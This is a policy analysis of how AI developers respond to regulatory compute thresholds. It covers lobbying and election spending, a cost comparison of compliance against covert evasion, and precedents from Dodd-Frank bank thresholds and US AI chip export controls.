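Most interviewees feared companies would get weak rules or none. One mentioned attempts to raise the EU's compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Only three interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet found a way to make much money from their products, so they had little to protect. The other said the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs."

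A former congressional staffer was more suspicious, and thought a large company might want the law to require what it already did, so that it could avoid new costs while competitors had to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this description, since the company said the bill would write existing practices into law. But a company that sincerely wanted safer competitors would have asked for the same thing.

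The interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies can influence which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal, for example by publishing safety policies that later become the model for a law. Interviewees mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews. Still, most thought industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

The study shows what informed outsiders worried about, but it doesn't measure how much influence companies had. The researchers chose people partly through their own contacts and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They finished before California amended SB 1047 and before any American state enacted a compute threshold. The claim that developers had no business to protect is out of date, because the leading ones now sell their models on a large scale.

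The point about billion-dollar training runs has proved more accurate. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and a run of 10^26 about $140 million. If compliance costs $5 million, it adds 36 percent to the cost of the smaller run, under 4 percent to the larger one and half a percent to a run costing $1 billion. A leading developer that wanted to burden smaller rivals should therefore ask for a low threshold. None of the company letters and submissions described in earlier sections asked for one. Anthropic wanted California's threshold to move only upward, and Microsoft wanted the EU's to be ten times higher. The clearest attempt to burden a rival, in this case Meta, was Microsoft's request for a stricter reading of the open-source exemption.

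Revenue tests weaken the charge further. California, New York and Illinois excuse developers with revenue up to $500 million from the heavier duties, so these laws give OpenAI or Google little protection from a startup. Once a startup owes the full duties, a $5 million compliance bill is at most 1 percent of its revenue. However, the EU's threshold has no revenue test and is low enough for the cost to matter to a company like Mistral.

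*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and have more often made clever use of existing rules. It also predicts that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, will seek influence over an AI regulator because AI threatens their income. But the paper opposes a central government regulator and treats capture by any of these groups as a reason not to create one.

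Research critical of the industry mostly documents pressure for weaker rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. These arguments favour less regulation, which would usually help small rivals too. The evidence of capture in Stigler's sense is therefore weak for compute thresholds, and the more ordinary worry that companies will get the rules loosened is better supported.

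### Any fixed number goes out of date

A developer's request to raise a threshold can be self-interested and still be right, because regulators may need to raise it even if no company asks. Epoch forecasts about 235 notable models above 10^26 by 2030 and concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

One rough test of whether Microsoft asked for too much in the EU is how many developers a threshold would cover. Prović noted that the drafters of the code of practice had 5 to 15 companies in mind for its strictest chapter. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, so by that standard the old threshold was roughly right in mid-2025. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only xAI and perhaps Anthropic among the developers with estimates.

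The same request looks more reasonable by the start of 2027. Epoch expects about 30 models above 10^26 by then. If they are spread among developers as the earlier ones were, they will belong to about 11 companies. That estimate is very uncertain, with about 4 companies in the low scenario and 29 in the high one, but Microsoft's figure may turn out to be accurate, only about 18 months early.

This reasoning assumes that the law should cover whichever companies are the largest. If the aim is to cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the growing number of models above 10^26 isn't a flaw in the threshold. A model that was dangerous in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2030, when many more companies can afford to train one like it. People who call a threshold outdated often don't say which aim they mean, and developers have an obvious reason to prefer the first.

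If the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, they would be 25 times larger after the two years that the FRONTIER Act allows between reviews, so the threshold would need very large increases to keep up. A bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would avoid this problem by defining a frontier model by its capabilities, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. That would help companies with large but mediocre models and hurt companies with efficient ones, the opposite of what a higher compute threshold does.

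Lawmakers could also set the threshold relative to the largest known training run. Epoch's middle scenario has about 11 new models in 2030 that use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest, so a threshold set at one tenth would keep the number of covered models manageable. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations. But if another company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and exempt nearly every model on Epoch's list, even though none of them had become safer. Developers would also have to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which many keep secret.

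## What does lobbying cost, and what would covert evasion cost?

Most large AI developers pay a few million dollars a quarter to lobby the US federal government. Some, along with their executives and investors, have spent far more on elections. The cost of secretly training above a compute threshold is much harder to know, because a company that did it would be unlikely to disclose what it spent. Known penalties and training costs give a rough range, but the estimate depends heavily on the chance of discovery, which is mostly a guess.

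### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Companies must report quarterly what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia each spent more on lobbying than in any previous quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The figures for Google and Microsoft are for an earlier quarter and come from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

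| Company | Quarter | Federal lobbying in that quarter | Longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | $26.3 million in 2025 |
| Nvidia | July–September 2026 | $2.15 million | $6.0 million in January–September 2026 |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million | About $5.6 million in January–September 2026 |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million | About $3.8 million in January–September 2026 |
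| Google | October–December 2025 | $3.4 million | $13.1 million in 2025 |
| Microsoft | October–December 2025 | $2.4 million | At least $8 million a year since 2021 |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* takes its 2025 totals for Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, from Bloomberg. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying statute.

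These sums are small for such companies. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the same three months, or $5.9 million about every 12 minutes.

Only part of the money can have gone toward compute thresholds. Anthropic's filing for the third quarter also lists children's online safety, chip exports, data center electricity costs and an executive order renaming AI "superintelligence." OpenAI lobbied on copyright and antitrust protection as well as safety oversight, and Nvidia on 6G networks and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, which relays a report by The Verge. If a tenth of Anthropic's federal lobbying spending in the first nine months of 2026 went toward thresholds, that was about $560,000.

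The filings also don't show whether a company supported or opposed any particular provision on the subjects it listed, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Anthropic has supported several laws with compute thresholds, so some of its lobbying money may have gone toward keeping them.

Each total is therefore an upper limit on what a company spent on threshold lobbying in Washington, but the companies also lobby in Sacramento and Brussels. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted about €10 million a year for Meta and €7 million for Microsoft in the EU's lobby register. Those sums also cover many subjects other than compute thresholds.

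### Election spending

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI companies, their investors and their staff fund several of them. The amounts they announce are usually much larger than the amounts they spend.

| Network | Announced | Recorded | Spent on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $140 million raised | $80.8 million in donations | $37.3 million |
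| Meta's four committees | $65 million from Meta | $40 million after refunds | At least $3.8 million, in California alone |
| Public First | Over $80 million raised by its nonprofit | $12.9 million in donations to its PACs | $23.3 million by late October 2026 |

Leading the Future, which wants a single federal rule in place of state laws, said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page compiled from federal election records, shows much less, listing $50 million from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

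Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, may hold part of the difference. According to NOTUS, a news site, a nonprofit that avoids phrases such as "vote for" can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI and report only its total fundraising, once a year. The recorded spending therefore probably understates what the whole campaign spent.

Meta put $65 million into its committees, but they had returned $25 million by the end of August 2026. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments," according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which relays a New York Times report. Brockman also reportedly canceled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

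The third network, Public First, supports stricter AI rules, so its spending doesn't count toward the cost of fighting thresholds. In June, its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, claimed to have raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) has given the nonprofit $40 million in total but says the money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate."

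Anthropic's employees gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's PACs, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The PACs spent more than their recorded donations, so the record is probably incomplete.

### What does the money buy?

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying is about $220 for every dollar spent. It comes from a study of a tax holiday that Congress granted in 2004. American multinationals normally owed up to 35 percent tax on foreign profits they brought home, and the holiday temporarily cut this to an effective 5.25 percent. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared the tax savings of companies that had lobbied for the holiday with what they had spent on lobbying.

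This return is a poor guide to what a typical campaign earns, because the study covers one that was extremely successful. If only one in 50 similar campaigns had won and the others had gained nothing, the average return would have been $4.40 per dollar spent.

The estimate may also be too high for the tax holiday itself. Many companies would have left their profits abroad rather than pay 35 percent, so part of the estimated saving was tax they would never have paid. More than 800 companies used the holiday, and most had not lobbied for it. Since a company could get the lower rate without lobbying, each dollar it spent on lobbying would have bought much less than $220.

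Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, avoided the first problem by studying all federal energy bills in one two-year Congress, including those that failed. She found that lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing only very slightly. The bills were worth so much to the companies that the average return was still over 130 percent, though this is far below the 22,000 percent for the tax holiday.

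Election spending is harder to assess because a candidate can win without helping the donors. The race most closely connected to a compute threshold was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026, in which Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts AI companies' total spending on the race at $27 million.

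Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost. But the RAISE Act had become law six months earlier, and his defeat didn't change its threshold. The winner, Micah Lasher, told both AI companies on election night that he wouldn't take his cues from either. The campaign may have made other legislators more reluctant to sponsor similar bills, although Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed one with the same threshold 13 days after the primary.

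The general election went worse for the industry. Leading the Future spent the most, $5.2 million, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Most of the other Republicans that AI super PACs supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted cryptocurrency and AI groups together and found that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

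Most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, including $64 million in one Ohio race, so White's count is weaker evidence about AI groups than it seems. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The defeats also came in a bad year for Republicans. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Graham might have lost no matter who supported her. But AI money may have hurt some candidates. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

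Claimed win rates are no more informative than lists of defeats. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modeled itself, claimed to have supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Technology companies did much better in California. At least nine business-backed Democrats won seats in the state legislature, many against more progressive opponents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading* (2026). California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. A separate Meta committee spent $2.6 million on five legislative candidates, at least three of whom won.

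These seats may matter more for a compute threshold than most seats in Congress, because only California's legislature can change the threshold in SB 53. But California Leads says it doesn't campaign for any particular issue, and the new members will vote on housing and health care far more often than on frontier AI.

Donors can point to cryptocurrency as a precedent for election spending that led to a law. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and in 2025 Congress passed a bill on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to ordinary currencies. A CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu presents the law as a result of the spending. The spending probably helped, but President Trump also wanted the law.

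Political spending can also support thresholds. While one developer pays to remove a threshold, a competitor's staff may be paying to elect the legislator who wrote it. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### What would secrecy cost?

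Misstating a number costs almost nothing, but hiding a whole training run could be expensive, because precautions against discovery could make the chips less productive. If those precautions slowed the chips from 40 percent of their top speed to 32 percent, the run would need 25 percent more chip-hours. That would add $35 million to a run costing $140 million, or $250 million to one costing $1 billion. The run would also take longer, and a delay of a few months might hurt a leading developer more than the added expense.

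A secret also becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each of n people independently has a chance r of reporting the company within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)^n. If r is 1 percent, this chance is 39 percent with 50 people and 87 percent with 200. If r is 0.1 percent, it falls to 5 percent and 18 percent.

Nobody knows the right value of r for AI engineers. Many own valuable shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to stay silent, but some have resigned and warned the public about their company's work. California and the EU protect certain employees who report violations, which should raise r a little.

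After hiding the run, the developer has to keep lying about it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that misleads investors about a serious legal danger may be liable for fraud. Large customers could cancel contracts, and a government could refuse to buy from a supplier that had lied to its regulators. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would lose $100 million a year if its sales fell by 1 percent.

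Misleading the public can be expensive, as cases outside AI law show. In a case connected to the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay the state $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled users, according to Sözcü's *Meta’nın kârı beklentinin yüzde 50 altında kaldı*. Meta had also agreed in August to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health.

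These cases involved enormous numbers of users, while a developer that understated its training compute might harm nobody directly, so they are better evidence of the worst outcome than of the likely one. Investors weren't visibly alarmed. Meta published its results hours after the New Mexico ruling, and its shares then rose by as much as 7 percent.

### What can regulators fine?

The laws with compute thresholds allow very different fines, and the state maximums are low for companies of this size.

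| Rule | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | $1 million per violation per day |

The federal figure comes from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It applies to the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, and the Act's sponsors may settle on a different penalty. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the other two state laws, so the calculations below assume that its maximums match New York's.

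A developer that hid a model would probably commit several violations, such as failing to file a report or making a false statement. The fine for a single violation in California is less than half of what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in one quarter, but the state can fine the developer for each one. If courts found ten violations in each of the three states and imposed the maximum fine for each, the developer would owe $10 million in California and $28 million each in New York and Illinois, or $66 million in total.

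A daily penalty adds up faster. Under the June draft, one violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

The EU can impose by far the largest fines, because its maximum rises with a company's revenue. If Meta earned its third-quarter revenue in all four quarters, it would take in about $258 billion, and the maximum fine of 3 percent would be roughly $7.8 billion. The Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect information as well as for breaking the underlying duties. But it has discretion over the amount, and would probably reserve the maximum for something much worse than a late report.

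### Comparing the three choices

Complying with a reporting duty is fairly cheap for a frontier developer. Ten employees at $400,000 each, plus $1 million for an outside audit, would cost $5 million a year. These figures are assumed, and the total may be too high for a company that already did most of the work voluntarily.

Hiding a whole run would cost far more than that, but the next table assumes concealment costs nothing, which is the case most favorable to evasion. It shows how likely discovery would have to be for compliance to be the better choice. The second column covers the $5 million reporting duty. The third covers the training cap from the earlier example, where evasion would gain the developer $5 billion. No such cap exists, so the penalties in that column only illustrate the effect of sums this size.

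| Loss if discovered | Reporting duty | Training cap |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation in California) | Evasion pays even if discovery is certain | Evasion pays even if discovery is certain |
| $66 million (ten violations in each of three states) | 8 percent | Evasion pays even if discovery is certain |
| $365 million (one federal violation lasting a year) | 1.4 percent | Evasion pays even if discovery is certain |
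| $7.8 billion (largest EU fine for a company of Meta's size) | 0.06 percent | 64 percent |

Complying with the reporting duty costs a developer less on average than evading it, even under quite pessimistic assumptions about enforcement. If discovery would cost the developer $365 million in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, compliance is cheaper even when evasion has a 98 percent chance of going undetected. The exception is a developer that expects to pay one small state fine and suffer no other consequences. That outcome seems unlikely for a well-known company, but the state laws don't guarantee the larger loss.

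A developer that complies may still find lobbying worthwhile. If the reporting duty would otherwise last ten years, repealing it would save the developer $50 million. A lobbying effort costing $560,000, the illustrative share of Anthropic's budget above, would pay for itself if it raised the chance of repeal by slightly more than 1 percentage point.

The election campaigns are harder to justify by these savings alone. If only one developer benefited, Leading the Future's $37.3 million would have to raise the chance of repeal by about 75 percentage points. If ten developers benefited equally, 7.5 points would be enough, but the donors would still have to believe that the money had a large effect on this one rule. They more likely wanted to prevent a range of future laws, including stricter ones that would cost them far more than $5 million a year.

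For the training cap, the price of lobbying has very little effect on the choice between lobbying and evasion. With the earlier figures of a 30 percent chance of winning and a $100 million budget, a developer that could evade for free but would lose $7.8 billion if discovered should prefer lobbying only if the chance of discovery is above 46 percent. A budget of $250 million, as much as the cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent on the midterms, raises that figure to only 48 percent.

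The chance of winning matters much more. If it fell from 30 to 10 percent, lobbying would remain the better choice only if the chance of discovery were at least 59 percent. Developers can learn something about their chance of winning from past votes and amendments, but the chance of discovery is harder to estimate. In the example of 200 employees, it rose from 18 to 87 percent when each employee's chance of reporting the company rose from 0.1 to 1 percent. That change would lead the developer to lobby instead of evading the cap.

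## What have firms done about thresholds in banking and chip exports?

Banks and chipmakers have dealt with numerical thresholds for longer than AI developers have. From 2010, US banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced stricter supervision, and since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain performance levels. Firms under either rule could lobby against it, adjust their business to stay below the limit, or cheat.

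### The $50 billion threshold for banks

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after several large financial firms nearly collapsed. The act required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to apply tougher rules to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank has enough capital to survive a crisis, and write "living wills" explaining how they could be wound down safely. They also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through a loss of funding, and limit how much any one customer or trading partner could owe them.

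*Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (Labonte and Perkins, 2017), a report for Congress, counted 27 American companies and 12 US units of foreign banks large enough for the Fed's stress tests. They ranged from CIT Group, with about $50 billion in assets, to JPMorgan Chase, with $2.6 trillion. The report defended size as a simple and transparent stand-in for risk, much as others have defended training compute. But it found no natural gap near $50 billion that separates dangerous banks from harmless ones.

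Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was still below the threshold in 2015 when its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate to raise it. He warned that the threshold would "stifle our ability to provide credit to our clients," Fortune (2023) reported. Mother Jones (2023) put the cost of SVB's lobbying at half a million dollars.

Banks already above the threshold wanted to abolish it. PNC, BB&T, Fifth Third and others lobbied together as the Regional Bank Coalition (2017), which told senators that the threshold was "arbitrary." The coalition wanted a council of regulators to pick out risky banks one at a time, judging their complexity and links to other institutions as well as their size. A bank would have been exempt from the rules unless the council voted by a two-thirds majority to include it. The House had passed such a bill in December 2016 by 254 votes to 161.

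Americans for Financial Reform (2015), an advocacy group that opposed the change, pointed out that the law already required regulators to scale the duties to each bank's size and complexity, so a $60 billion bank did not have to meet the same standards as JPMorgan.

Some smaller banks had doubts too. American Banker reported that the Mid-Size Bank Coalition of America prepared to oppose an early version of the House bill unless its sponsor changed the wording, possibly because the new system would have let regulators select a bank with $40 billion in assets, which was exempt under the old threshold.

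In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold instead of abolishing it. Banes, De Ghenghi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Visual Memorandum* that the act raised the minimum to $100 billion. Between $100 billion and $250 billion, the Fed had discretion over most of the duties, which it settled in new rules in 2019. Many reports describe a rise from $50 billion to $250 billion, which is only partly right.

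| Bank's assets | Main extra duties before 2018 | Main extra duties from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Stress tests, living wills, liquidity rules | A risk committee |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Same, scaled to the bank | Fed stress test every two years, some liquidity rules |
| $250 billion to $700 billion | Same, scaled to the bank | Fed stress test every year, tighter liquidity rules |

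The banks' lobbying probably helped, but its effect is hard to isolate because others also wanted a higher threshold. The record of a March 2015 hearing in the U.S. Congress contains letters from both bank coalitions and a newspaper article reporting that Dennis Lockhart, a senior Fed official, endorsed raising the figure. The same difficulty arose with Microsoft's request for a higher EU compute threshold.

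### Banks that held their size below the line

While the Dodd–Frank Act's $50 billion threshold was in force, some banks lawfully avoided it by keeping their assets below it. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the act's thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks.

*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) estimates what the rules cost banks from how banks shrink to stay below the thresholds. Its reasoning is that a bank will shrink to avoid a rule only if the profit it gives up is smaller than the cost of complying. A more expensive rule will therefore lead larger banks to shrink, not just those that would otherwise be slightly above the threshold, and more banks will end up just below it.

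The cost of the rule, as a share of profit, then follows from the size of the largest bank that finds it worthwhile to shrink:

cost ≈ 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

Here d is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that bank's natural size to the threshold. For a bank that would otherwise have $52.4 billion in assets, d is about 0.047 and the cost is about 0.11 percent of profit. The bank gives up nearly 5 percent of its size but much less of its profit, because the loans it forgoes would have been barely profitable.

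Alvero and colleagues took bank sizes from regulatory filings for 2001 to 2019, about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks with at least $1 billion in assets. They assumed that without the rules, bank sizes would follow a power law, a smooth curve on which larger banks are steadily rarer. They then looked for sizes at which there were more banks than the curve predicts while the Dodd-Frank thresholds were in force. They found such excesses at $50 billion and at $10 billion, where some lighter duties began, but none at $20 billion or $40 billion, and none at either threshold before 2010. A preference for round numbers therefore probably doesn't explain the excesses.

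By one estimate, the duties that start at $10 billion in assets cost a bank 0.41 percent of its yearly profit, and crossing $50 billion cost another 0.11 percent. A bank with $50 billion in assets earned about $800 million a year, so the two sets of duties together cost it about $4.16 million a year, of which the $50 billion threshold accounted for only about $880,000.

Banks had claimed far higher costs than the study found. Deron Smithy of Regions Financial told the Senate Banking Committee that his bank alone was spending roughly an extra $200 million, according to American Banker. Regions had $125 billion in assets in 2017, and a bank of that size would pay about $10 million a year at the study's rates. The figures may not cover the same rules, and costs might rise faster than profits in larger banks. But industry surveys also gave much higher figures, from 1.8 to 9.9 percent of profit,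 and Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerated to win looser rules.

The half a million dollars SVB spent on lobbying looks like a good investment even on the study's low estimate. If the threshold moved, a bank that stayed at $50 billion in assets would save $8.8 million over ten years. With savings of that size, SVB's lobbying would have paid for itself by raising the chance of success by about 6 percentage points. SVB was growing fast and could expect to save more.

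After Congress changed the law, the bunching of banks at $50 billion almost disappeared. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) found that banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often under the new rules. It also found new bunching just below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Some of the growth came from pandemic aid and inflation, which increased bank deposits at the same time.

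These studies can't rule out cheating because they rely on the sizes that banks report. A bank that secretly understated its assets would look the same as one that lawfully stayed small. Widespread fraud is unlikely, though, because auditors and examiners check banks' accounts, and a bank near the threshold would have gained less than $1 million a year by cheating.

### The dispute over Silicon Valley Bank

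SVB had just passed $50 billion in assets when Congress raised the threshold, and by early 2022 it had about $220 billion. It had invested much of this in long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose, and 94 percent of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

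Senator Warren's office (2023) blamed both the bank's risk management and the 2018 act, which it said had exempted SVB from regular stress tests and from stricter rules on liquidity and risk. The economist Dean Baker told The Intercept (2023) that the failure was "a 100 percent avoidable problem" because the old law would have required such tests. SVB was not entirely exempt, since the 2019 rules still provided for a Fed stress test every two years for a bank of its final size. But the old law would have imposed the full set of duties on banks with at least $50 billion in assets.

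In its 2023 review, the Fed mainly blamed SVB's managers and also faulted supervisors for acting too slowly, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Starling Advisory Group, which the Fed commissioned to conduct a second review, concluded in September 2026 that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay to a culture of risk aversion and unclear authority, and found that the 2018 changes had not caused the delay.

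Warren said the new review appeared to "rewrite history," according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). She had already objected to the choice of Starling because of its connections to Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Fed when it wrote the 2019 rules. The Fed has published only the preliminary findings.

Even if Starling is right about the delay, and supervisors were slow for reasons unrelated to the 2018 act, stricter rules might still have forced SVB to fix its problems without waiting for a supervisor to act. There is no way to test how the bank would have fared under the old law.

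### Nvidia redesigns its chips

The first US limits on AI chips took effect in October 2022. Companies needed a license to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800. It had the same processing power as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. Nvidia later made a similar version of the H100, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

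The Commerce Department closed this gap a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the October 2023 rule replaced the limit on data exchange with one on performance density, or processing power relative to chip area. The rule also created a "gray zone" of weaker chips that companies could sell only after notifying the government. Under the rule, the A800 and H800 needed licenses.

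Nvidia responded with the H20. Under the rule, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. For a chip of the H20's density, the gray zone began at a score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. Nvidia also gave the H20 more memory than the H100. The rule didn't restrict memory, and the extra memory made the chip useful for running trained models.

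These redesigns were lawful, but they gave Nvidia only temporary relief. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it could no longer use. The government eased the restriction that summer.

### Nvidia lobbies for the H200

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 scores about 16,000, more than three times the main limit of 4,800, so Nvidia could not have brought it under the limit with a small redesign. Lau and colleagues report that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had become close to Trump.

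The sequence suggests that Huang's lobbying mattered, although some officials had their own reason to agree. They argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia could gain far more than its lobbying budget of a few million dollars a year, since its sales in China had reached about $17 billion in the year to January 2025.

Export approval led to few sales, at least at first. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but neither chipmaker had shipped any. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

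### Smuggling, alleged and established

Other people allegedly got chips into China without permission. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on November 17, the Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. In one recent case, a Californian man was accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips.

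The largest allegation is that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes this claim, which dates from October 2025.

| Claim about Megaspeed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation | Both departments confirm this |
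| It helped send about $2 billion worth of chips to China | Unproven; Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and the November statement announced no charges |
| Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025 | Both departments confirm this |
| A Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after that | The New York Times reported this; Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission |

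On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to sell them American technology, and officials will normally refuse to grant one. The department based the listing on a risk that chips could reach unauthorized users, not on a finding that they had.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect because it left out a provision covering goods made abroad, and a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's chips. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

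### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data center outside China to avoid the limits without smuggling chips. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models this way on advanced Nvidia chips, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The export rules covered chip shipments, so renting didn't necessarily break them.

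A new rule, in effect since November 19, restricts this with another compute threshold. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will give a company based in China or another restricted country computing power with a total score above 12 million. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits TechCrunch. At 40 percent efficiency, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and nearly 11 years to perform 10^26.

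The drafters expected companies to look for ways around the new limit. They counted linked data centers as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run across several sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer that trains models on behalf of a restricted company. Suppliers must ask who owns a data center's customers, and if the data center won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

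The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if they file regular reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data center changes how it uses them. Data centers that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a license.

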